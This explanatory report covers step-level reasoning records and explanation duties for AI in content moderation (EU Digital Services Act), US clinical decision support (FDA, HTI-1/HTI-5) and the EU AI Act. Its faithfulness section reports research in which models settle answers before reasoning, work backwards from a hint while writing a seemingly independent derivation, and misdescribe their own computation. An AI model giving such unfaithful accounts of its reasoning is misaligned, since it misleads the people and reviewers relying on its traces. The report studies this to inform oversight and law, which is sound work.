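# Step-level explanation requirements for AI in medicine, content moderation and EU high-risk logging: reasoning recorded at the time versus summaries written afterwards

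## What is a step-level record of reasoning?

A step-level record of reasoning keeps each intermediate step of a decision separately and in order, with its inputs and result. Such records matter more now that AI systems recommend treatments to clinicians, remove posts from social networks and help employers choose whom to interview, because people have a right to question these decisions. Depending on the setting, the law may require an explanation of the decision, a log of what the system did, or both.

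Many current language models also write out their reasoning before they give an answer, in text that researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines the wider category, externalised reasoning, as reasoning whose intermediate steps appear in a form that an observer can inspect, such as text, symbols or a record of the tools used. A trace becomes a step-level record only when somebody saves it, divides the continuous text into steps and attaches the inputs and result of each. It is harder to establish whether the steps describe what produced the answer.

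### One removed post and its paperwork

In an invented case, a woman posts a comment about a councillor in her town. She quotes his remark that the families of a local ethnic minority "breed like rats" and asks whether he is fit for office. Forty-three users report the post. The platform sends it to a language model along with the hate-speech policy and the number of reports. The model classifies it as hate speech, and the platform removes the post within seconds. The woman appeals, and nine days later the platform tells her the removal stands.

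Platforms are moving towards systems of this kind. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that Meta, whose content decisions the Board reviews, and other companies are actively preparing to use large language models to enforce their rules. The Board hopes this will give users better explanations and has asked the public for advice on transparency and appeals. At least one suitable model, gpt-oss-safeguard, is freely available. It takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A platform that runs such a model could end up with five documents about the woman's post.

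| Document | Who makes it | When | From what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log entry | The platform's software, automatically | As each event happens | The system's inputs, outputs and actions |
| Reasoning trace | The model | Before the verdict | The policy, the post and anything else in the prompt |
| Reasoning summary | Usually a second model | During the reasoning or just after it | The trace |
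| Statement of reasons | The platform, probably from a template | On removing the post | The verdict and the rule that it cites |
| Later rationale | A member of staff or a model | Nine days later, for the appeal | The post, the policy, the verdict and perhaps the log |

The event log entry contains the least information of these. It might hold the time, the post's number, the model and policy versions, a rule code and the action taken. An auditor can use it to reconstruct what happened and in what order, but can learn almost nothing about why.

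The trace is a few hundred words long. The central passage, in paraphrase, is that the post likens an ethnic group to rats, that rule H2.f forbids dehumanising comparisons, and that the policy has no exception for quotations. The trace contains no reference to the forty-three reports.

Whether a platform can keep the reasoning trace depends on the model. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and run it on their own machines, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes separate channels for the reasoning and the formatted verdict. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models and supplies a summary only on request. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* says that customers never see the raw text, that a different model writes the summary, and that most recent models return a summary only if the customer asks for one. For a platform using these hosted models,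 the only readable record it can file is a reasoning summary, a shortened rewriting that it cannot check against the original.

The rule code H2.f comes from a sample verdict in the user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard. The guide advises having the model "decide, then justify briefly", and the sample follows that order: a violation flag, the rule codes, a confidence level and a one-sentence rationale. The rationale reads: "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing." A language model writes from beginning to end, so this rationale is written after the decision, if only by a fraction of a second. It may well be the explanation that is kept, though. According to the guide, when Osprey, an open-source rules engine for moderation teams, calls the model, it logs the rule that made the call, the policy category returned and the model's rationale. The guide doesn't list the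 reasoning channel among the logged items, so a platform that wants to keep it should probably arrange that itself.

The woman sees two of the five documents. When the platform removes the post, she receives a statement of reasons, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users whose content or accounts they restrict. After the appeal, she receives the later rationale. Suppose she reads in it that the platform considered whether she was condemning the councillor's remark and found her intention unclear. The trace contains no record of this. The explanation may describe what a human reviewer thought on the ninth day, or it may just be standard wording for such letters.

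A warning in Wang (2026), *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, applies if a person decided the appeal and a language model drafted the letter. Wang separates predicting a human decision, giving a rationale for it and explaining it, and argues that a system can do well at the first two without its account tracking what led to the decision. Human explanations can have the same problem, as in research Wang cites where people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

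### Text before the answer, scores after it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. Developers train a reasoning model to write intermediate text first, so that the answer can draw on that text as well as on the question. Nwadike and colleagues explain that this helps because a single pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, whereas written steps let the model store a partial result, build on it and continue for as long as the problem requires. The trace can therefore be part of the computation that produces the answer, which is the best reason to take it seriously as evidence. But the answer can also depend directly on the question, bypassing the written steps.

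Much moderation software produces no written reasoning. OpenAI describes a traditional classifier as learning from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy. Some newer models apply a written policy but still return no text. *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026) reports on PolicyLM-1.7B, which applies a plain-English policy in under 50 milliseconds and outputs only whether the content falls into a category.

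Engineers explain outputs like these with feature-attribution methods, which estimate afterwards how much each part of the input counted. The best known are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many copies of the post with different words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates the model's scores, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It averages the change each word makes to the score over every order in which the words could be added. In practice, SHAP has to approximate this average because the number of orders grows very fast with the number of words.

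Suppose the model gives the woman's post a hate-speech score of 0.05 without the group's name or "rats", 0.10 with only the name, 0.30 with only "rats", and 0.90 with both. Adding "rats" before the name raises the score by 0.25, and adding it after the name raises the score by 0.80, so "rats" receives the average, 0.525. Adding the name raises the score by 0.05 or 0.60, so the name receives 0.325. The two values sum to 0.85, the difference between 0.90 and 0.05. Neither value shows that the offence lies almost entirely in combining the name with "rats".

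Scores like these are outside estimates, based on how the model's behaviour changes when the input changes. A trace is text from the model itself, which doesn't make it more likely to be right, though it does make it feel more authoritative.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

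An explanation can be useful without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would work better with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would steer them towards the correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked. Their more realistic example is a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, that produces a text about the model's decision. This text is likely to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. A model-drafted letter rejecting the woman's appeal would be much the same.

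Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because readers who do not know how the model works can judge only whether its explanation convinces them. A moderator who reads a trace and finds it sensible has therefore learned only that it is plausible. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention. For attribution scores, one can use ablation, which means erasing the words with the highest scores and seeing whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to fail in some cases, since explanations simplify, and they would rather grade faithfulness by degree than pass or fail it.

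Nwadike and colleagues point out that a trace can be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on, and still be wrong. Suppose the platform's policy contains an exception for quotations and the model overlooked it. A trace containing the words "no exception for quotations" would be faithful but mistaken, and the woman could use it on appeal to show the model's error.

### Four properties that come apart

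People who ask for the reasoning behind a decision tend to want a record that is faithful, complete, made at the time of the decision and unaltered since. A record can have some of these properties without the others.

Timing is the easiest to confuse with truth. A trace appears before its answer, but the model may have settled on that answer before finishing the trace. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning after each sentence and making the model answer at once. This produced a series of provisional answers, the first given without any reasoning. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the provisional answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model continued reasoning for another 760 tokens on average.

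Researchers who look inside models have found answers even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could tell from a model's internal activity whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to reverse the decision, the model's written reasoning often justified the new one. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), the answer "Canberra" already ranked first inside the model at the question mark, long before "Australia" appeared in its reasoning.

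Other experiments found less evidence of early answers. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 4% of the answers that the model eventually got right were available after its first step. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to find early answers to multiple-choice questions in a reasoning model with seven billion parameters. A quarter of the way through the trace, a program trained to read the model's internal activity identified the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. This is weak evidence against the earlier finding, because the attempt used a smaller model and a narrower window of text than the study it followed. Together, the results suggest that how early an answer can be detected depends heavily on the task and the model. A moderation verdict resembles a multiple-choice question, and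 the evidence on those conflicts, so these studies can't show when the model settled on removing the woman's post.

If a model reaches its verdict before writing its reasons, the fact that the reasons come first in the trace is not good evidence that they produced the verdict. The trace may still be true, since the written reasons may be the same ones that led to the verdict.

Conversely, an account can come later and be faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigonometry problem whose prompt included the hint that the answer was 4. The trace written at the time contained a derivation that ended at 4, but researchers who later analysed the model's internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint. The trace was misleading, and the later analysis was right because the researchers examined the computation itself. Asking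 the model afterwards is much less reliable. The paper also describes a model adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it had reached the answer, it described carrying digits and left out the lookup table.

Papers disagree about whether an explanation must be complete to be faithful. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors, though it need not describe every internal computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace that omits a factor may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any explanation in ordinary language leaves out detail. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also makes completeness a condition of faithfulness, but treats it as logically independent of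 whether the trace helps to cause the answer, because a trace can do that and still omit information in the prompt that mattered.

For records that people will use in disputes, it seems better to distinguish the two. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction when they grade failures, calling one sort of trace "actively misleading" and another "lossy, not false". The woman's trace, for example, may accurately describe how the model applied rule H2.f even if the number of reports, forty-three, tipped the verdict. The platform could test this by ablation, which means deleting the number from the prompt and rerunning the model many times, because the same prompt can give different verdicts. If the post usually stays up without the number, the trace left out the fact that the woman would most want to know.

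Someone may have edited the trace, overwritten it, or kept a summary and discarded the original. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each response, which customers must pass back unchanged when a conversation continues. The copy lets the model pick up its own reasoning, and the customer cannot read it. Even perfect protection against alteration would establish only that the text is the one the model wrote, and that text could already have been misleading on the day of the removal.

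The woman, the platform's lawyers and any court that hears her complaint would face the same three questions. What must the platform legally tell her and keep, and would the answer differ for software that advises a doctor or a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk? If the platform produces the trace, what does it prove about how the model reached its verdict? How can engineers make and check traces so that they prove more?

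## What must clinical decision support explain?

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. US device law makes explanation a condition of lighter regulation. Software may escape regulation as a medical device if the doctor using it can check its recommendations for herself rather than having to take them on trust. Unlike the EU law that entitles the woman in the example to a statement of reasons, US device law does not give the doctor a right to an explanation.

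### The four criteria for exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and these have long included software intended for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the main statute on food, drugs and devices. Under section 520(o)(1)(E), software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

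1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
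4. Its purpose is to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance is not binding, and the word "should" in it means only that something is recommended.

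The criteria on images and medical information limit what data the software may use. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. Software may use a radiologist's written report, but an AI system that reads the scan itself is a device however well it explains its output. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is also a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. Explanation therefore makes a legal difference only for software that advises professionals using records, test results and published evidence.

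### What the doctor has to be able to review

FDA recommends that the maker tell the doctor, in the software or its labelling, what the product is for and which users and patients it is intended for. The maker should say which medical information the product needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. It should also explain in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. This explanation should cover the general approach (such as machine learning or a panel of experts), the data and the results of clinical studies, so that the doctor can judge whether the patients in the data resemble her own and whether performance is untested or erratic in some groups.

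FDA's remaining recommendation concerns the patient being treated, while the others cover information about the product that would be the same for every patient. The output should present the relevant facts about the patient and point out anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data. FDA adds that it will help the doctor to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to guideline criteria or by ranking the options under a stated scheme. This is the closest FDA comes to recommending a step-by-step explanation.

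The examples make the standard clearer. In one that passes, software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the practice guidelines it implements, describes how the patient's information matches the guidelines' criteria for each option, and indicates whether any expected information is missing from the record. In another that passes, software ranks cancer drugs by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. It shows the doctor the basis of the ranking, the studies that most closely match her patient, and the full study reports with a note on the strength of each.

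A tool that ranks treatments for depression works in much the same way, but FDA considers it a device. The tool discloses its inputs and leaves the doctor plenty of time. However, it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies closest to the patient's case or other considerations, such as drug label warnings. FDA concludes that the doctor therefore cannot review the basis of the ranking.

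Another example that fails is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses a summary of its performance. Despite the large dataset and good detection rate, FDA objects that the doctor cannot tell which information the software considers from the patient's record or the radiologist's report, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. The doctor also has no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

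Even a complete explanation doesn't help a doctor who has no time to read it. FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the independent-review criterion. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it displays an explanation with the warning. FDA also considers how automated the software is, because it is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. This bias can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. FDA argues that urgency makes both errors more likely. It cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper, but the point that doctors need time to read an explanation hardly depends on that source.

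### What changed from 2022

FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter about what counts as a recommendation. Software had to offer options, and a single answer or a risk score for a particular disease was too specific to qualify.

As of 2026, software that gives a single answer still fails the recommendation criterion, so it is legally a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. FDA's examples include software that recommends one specific antibiotic, predicts future cardiovascular events, or gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. FDA will, however, regulate a cardiovascular tool that predicts events in the next 24 hours.

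This policy relies more heavily on independent review. A doctor who receives one answer instead of a list of options doesn't see the alternatives, and depends on the explanation to learn why the software didn't recommend them.

FDA now considers time pressure mainly under the independent-review criterion. In 2022, it also counted time pressure against software under the recommendation criterion. The 6 January 2026 version of the new guidance dropped this but left stray references to it. The 29 January version lists only one correction, the deletion of those references. Several of that version's examples of regulated devices still cite both criteria together.

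FDA has also softened its wording about method. In 2022, it recommended a summary of the logic or methods behind the recommendations. It now recommends a summary of the general approach, which "could include, for example, the logic or methods relied upon". A maker could read that as permission to say only that the software uses machine learning, although the mammogram example suggests that FDA would still expect to see the key variables.

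### Would a reasoning trace be enough?

FDA does not mention reasoning traces, but one of its examples is software that recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Suppose this software runs on a language model and the patient is a man with pneumonia. The trace records that he was in hospital last month and took an antibiotic there, and that a named guideline advises a different class of drug for such patients. The doctor can open the guideline, check the dates in the patient's record and see whether the recommendation follows.

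A trace like this covers the part of the explanation that concerns the patient, probably better than a bare list of inputs would, but it covers very little of the rest. The maker would still have to describe the intended use, data requirements and validation studies in the labelling. Raw traces also tend to be long and repetitive, whereas FDA wants makers to avoid information overload by putting the most decision-relevant information first. A reasoning summary would suit that advice better, and it is usually all that a maker using a hosted model could show.

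Whether the trace has to be faithful depends on what "the basis" of a recommendation means. It could mean the guidelines, studies and facts about the patient that support the recommendation. The kidney and cancer examples fit this reading. An unfaithful trace might then still be adequate, because the doctor can compare the argument with the guideline and the patient's record without knowing how the model arrived at its answer. But "the basis" could also mean whatever actually produced the recommendation, which is the more natural reading of FDA's complaint that the doctor cannot learn which variables influenced the mammogram tool.

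The two readings give different results if the man's record also contains a note from the admitting doctor suggesting the same antibiotic. The model may have adopted the suggestion and then built an argument for it, much as the model in the trigonometry example worked backwards from a hint. The second doctor would find nothing wrong with the argument, but she would mistake a repetition of the admitting doctor's suggestion for an independent opinion. Deleting the note and rerunning the model several times would probably expose this, but a doctor on a ward round cannot be expected to do that, and FDA does not recommend that makers do it. The agency says some makers may need to do usability testing, which can show whether doctors understand an explanation but not whether it matches how the model reached its recommendation.

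A trace with proper labelling could therefore probably satisfy the independent-review criterion as FDA now interprets it. An unfaithful trace probably could too, at least until someone tested it.

### Could an unreviewable model qualify?

Many models give a recommendation without reasons, and FDA does not rule them out by type. It lists AI techniques among the approaches a maker might summarise, and it expects adequate background information however complex or proprietary the software is. Makers may also depart from FDA's guidance as long as the doctor can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation.

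A maker might therefore offer validation results, a list of inputs and attribution scores. The mammogram example suggests that validation results would not be enough without the other two. Attribution scores would at least identify the key variables, though they can mislead, as the scores for the woman's post did. If the doctor cannot review the basis for the software's recommendation, the software fails the criterion, even if it is more accurate than she is.

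Software that fails the explanation requirement is regulated as a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. An opaque model with strong clinical evidence can reach the market that way. This arrangement makes some sense, because either the doctor can check each recommendation or the agency oversees the product. The exemption is the weaker half, because a maker that considers its software exempt files no device application and so initially decides for itself whether its explanation is good enough.

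FDA's leniency about single answers will not cover software that bases a specific diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. That condition would be hard to meet with a language model that answers from its training data, but a model that retrieves and quotes named guidelines is more likely to meet it.

### The model card that came and went

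Separate federal rules cover the electronic health record systems in which much decision support runs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

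In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which added requirements for predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines these as technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that derive relationships from training or example data. This definition is broad enough to include both a simple regression and a large language model. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the requirements applied when a developer supplied such a tool as part of its certified software.

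From January 2025, those developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, which ONC likened to a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs
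- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that organisations could use the attributes to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) adds that the information could help clinicians comply with the federal rule against discrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools.

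All of this information described the model as a whole. A doctor could learn from the attributes that a sepsis score worked less well for some group of patients, but not why a particular patient's score was high.

ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to withdraw these requirements less than a year after they took effect. Its proposed rule of 29 December 2025, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one for decision support, which would have lost the model card. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports two reasons for dropping the card, a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and consistency with the White House's deregulatory policy on AI.

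The California Attorney General (2026) objected in a letter dated 27 February. The letter calls for transparency because it helps officials regulate these tools and enforce the law, and because the tools should promote equitable access to healthcare. ONC's discussion of clinical utility does not account for officials' need for this information. An investigator who suspects that a tool works badly for some group of patients would want to know what data it was trained on and how its developer validated it, even if no doctor had ever looked at that information.

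ONC went ahead with the changes in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which presents them as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a GAO report to Congress that gives the publication date as 28 October. The rule removes 14 criteria instead of the 34 ONC had proposed, but it still removes the model card. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the deleted provisions, which cover the display of source attributes, the developer's risk management, and the duty to keep both under review.

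Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for the removal as follows: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' actual readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, procurement and safety.

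The commenters' argument about readers seems stronger to me. A hospital chooses a tool once and then uses it on thousands of patients, so a model card can be useful even if no doctor opens it at the bedside. The saving is hard to weigh against that benefit because the department's estimate of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, not just the model card.

ONC's appeal to FDA works for tools such as sepsis alarms, which FDA treats as devices and whose safety it is responsible for. It does not work for software that meets the Cures Act criteria, which FDA does not regulate as a device. Nonalgorithmic notes that this leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum for many of the tools inside health records. Some of the card may still survive, because FDA recommends that makers of exempt software describe the intended use, the training data and the validation studies, which overlap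 a good deal with the source attributes. But makers need not follow these recommendations if they can enable independent review in another way. Hospitals that want all 31 attributes will have to write them into their contracts.

Records of individual cases can show things that no model card would. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI systems help decide whether to authorise treatments in advance, which is an insurance decision rather than advice to a clinician. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them, so the reviewers must have approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public knows this because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them. HTI-1 never required hospitals to keep a comparable record of how often doctors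 overrode a tool. Such a record would not have contained the AI's reasoning either, but a hospital could have used it to decide where to start investigating.

### Medical software under EU law

The EU has no counterpart to the independent-review exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that the manufacturer intends for diagnosing or treating patients is a medical device, even if a doctor can check every recommendation. Software that informs such decisions is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, and in a higher class if a bad decision could cause serious harm or death. For devices in class IIa or above, the manufacturer generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products.

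The AI Act relies on this classification. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require a notified body's assessment. Most AI that advises doctors on diagnosis or treatment therefore counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, including systems that classify emergency calls, prioritize ambulance dispatch, or triage emergency patients. These can be high-risk whether or not they are medical devices.

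A high-risk AI system must log events and come with instructions for the hospital, whether it is high-risk as a medical device or because its use is listed in Annex III. However, the Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision applies only to uses listed in Annex III. A patient sent to the back of the emergency queue on an AI system's advice may therefore be able to ask the hospital what part the system played, but a patient whose oncologist followed an AI system's treatment plan has no such right under the Act if the system is high-risk only as a device.

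The 2026 amendments to the AI Act mainly postponed the high-risk duties, and they appear to have left both routes open for medical software. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 to revise the device rules could have a bigger effect. It would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's annexes where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly.

The Medical Device Regulation requires instructions for use to state the device's intended purpose, its intended patients and users, its expected clinical benefits, its performance, and any remaining risks and contraindications. For software, they must also specify the hardware, network and security measures it needs. A doctor can learn from these instructions whether a tool suits her patient. Like the American model card, they are the same for everyone and do not explain how the software reached a particular recommendation.

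### What each rule asks for

None of these rules requires a step-by-step account of the system's reasoning. The table includes the AI Act's duties only where they apply to medical software.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Model or single case? | Steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures Act independent-review criterion, as FDA reads it | The health professional | Both | No, but FDA encourages showing how the logic applied to the patient |
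| HTI-1 source attributes (until 28 December 2026) | Users of certified health record software | Model | No |
| HTI-5 (from 28 December 2026) | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it | Neither | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, instructions for use | The user of the device | Model | No |
| EU AI Act, instructions for high-risk systems | The hospital, as deployer | Model | No |
| EU AI Act, right to an explanation (emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only as devices) | The affected patient | Single case | No, only the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

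## What must platforms tell users whose content they restrict?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to reasons for each decision against them. When a platform removes a post, it must send the author a statement of reasons containing the facts it relied on and the rule it applied. The DSA does not require the platform to keep or disclose the steps by which a model reached its decision.

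### The six items in a statement

Article 17, in the text that the Council of the EU published, covers every hosting service, meaning any service that stores information at its users' request. It applies when the service restricts something because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. Removing a post counts as a restriction, and so does demoting it, stopping payments for it or suspending the author's account. If the service knows how to contact the author, she is entitled to the statement from the day the restriction starts at the latest. It must contain at least:

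1. the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and which territory it covers
2. the facts and circumstances that the service relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative (it names the person who sent the notice only where strictly necessary)
3. any use of automated means in taking the decision, including whether software detected the content
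4. for allegedly illegal content, the legal ground and why the content is illegal on that ground
5. for content that allegedly breaks the terms, the contractual ground and why the content is incompatible with it
6. the routes of redress, such as a complaint to the platform, an outside dispute body or a court

The platform can easily give most of this information to the woman who quoted the councillor. It can tell her that it removed her comment by automated means under rule H2.f because the comment compares an ethnic group to animals, and that she can complain. Stating that the decision was automated would probably satisfy the third item, which does not mention the model's name, confidence or reasoning.

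It is less clear whether the statement must mention the forty-three reports. A "notice" is a report of illegal content under Article 16, so if the forty-three users only reported a breach of the platform's own rules, they sent no notices. Their reports could still be among the facts that the platform relied on, and if the number of reports changed the verdict, the natural reading is that the statement should mention it. But the platform wouldn't know this unless it had rerun the model without the number.

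The fifth item therefore requires only a justification. A platform can explain why a post breaks rule H2.f without knowing how its model came to apply the rule, but it cannot reliably list the facts behind the decision, as the second item requires, without knowing what influenced the model. The second item is the closest the DSA comes to requiring a faithful explanation.

### How specific must the statement be?

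Article 17(4) requires information that is clear, easy to understand and "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, object that this standard has no benchmark, so platforms decide for themselves how much detail to give.

However, the paragraph does contain a partial test, which is that the information must reasonably allow the user to make effective use of the routes of redress. A statement that the woman's comment "broke our hate speech rules" would fail this test, because she could only guess what to argue. If the statement identified the comparison with rats and added that the policy has no exception for quotations, she could reply that she was condemning the remark, or that the policy does have such an exception and the model failed to account for it. She would need one or two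 sentences about her own comment to do this, but not the whole trace.

### Complaints and outside dispute bodies

Article 20 requires online platforms, except most small ones, to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Either way, it must send a reasoned decision.

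A platform may use software alone to remove the post, but not to decide the complaint. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise that decision. The Act doesn't specify how closely they must review each case. A reviewer who approves a model's draft after a few seconds has arguably supervised the decision, though the woman would expect a closer review.

Article 20 also does not require the reviewer to read the original trace or assess the reasons for the removal. The letter on the ninth day can apparently uphold the decision for a new reason, such as the woman's unclear intention, without saying that the reason is new. This makes the reply a rationale written after the decision, even if the reviewer writes it honestly.

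If the woman is still dissatisfied, Article 21 lets her choose a certified dispute body independent of the platform. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and if she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. The decision does not bind either side, and she can go to court at any stage. Both sides must engage in good faith, but Article 21 gives the body no express power to demand the model's reasoning, so it may have to decide from the post, the policy and whatever the platform chooses to send.

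### How a platform fills in the form

Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission, with personal data removed. According to the Commission's guide, the database also leaves out the moderated content and the redress options. The Commission keeps statements searchable for six months and downloadable for 18, then moves the files to an archive.

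Each entry combines fixed choices with free text. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) counted 33 content fields in the January 2024 version, 23 with fixed choices and ten for free text. Of the free-text fields, only the one for facts and circumstances was always mandatory, and it allowed 5,000 characters. Ranucci and colleagues report that there were 35 fields by 2026, including a mandatory category field with 17 possible values.

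The woman's statement might produce an entry like this:

| Field | Type | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Fixed choice | Removal |
| Ground | Fixed choice | Incompatible with the terms |
| Category | Fixed choice | Illegal or harmful speech |
| Automated detection | Yes or no | No |
| Automated decision | Fully, partly or not | Fully |
| Contractual ground | Free text, up to 500 characters | Hate speech policy, rule H2.f |
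| Explanation of the ground | Free text, up to 2,000 characters | The content compares a protected group to animals |
| Facts and circumstances | Free text, up to 5,000 characters | We reviewed this content after a user report |

Every entry in the table is accurate, but the table omits most of what matters in her case. It has no field for an exception that the model considered and rejected, so the quotation is left out unless someone describes it in free text. The forty-three reports are recorded only as "a user report". The fields are unordered, so nobody can tell whether the model found the rule before examining the post or made its decision and then looked for a rule. The database doesn't contain the comment, so an outside reader can't check the entry against it.

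The trace is a few hundred words long, so a short account of it would fit easily into 5,000 characters and would be a better explanation.

### What the database studies found

Platforms have mostly given little detail about individual decisions. Kaushal and colleagues analysed more than 131 million statements that very large platforms submitted between 19 and 28 November 2023. In the field for facts and circumstances, Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences, one for content ("This content was determined to violate terms of use") and one for accounts. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok used a stock sentence that reported only that it had acted on its own initiative. Google Shopping gave a standard list of the kinds of information it considers in 99.5% of its statements. AliExpress was more specific. For example, it told one seller that a product had the wrong brand name.

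Google Shopping submitted 52% of the statements in the sample, so the overall figures describe product listings as much as speech. The stock sentences from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok are better evidence about social media, but they show what platforms filed in the database, not necessarily what users received. A platform could send a user a detailed notice and file a shorter version. It would then have to explain the difference, because Article 24(5) covers the statements themselves, with only personal data removed.

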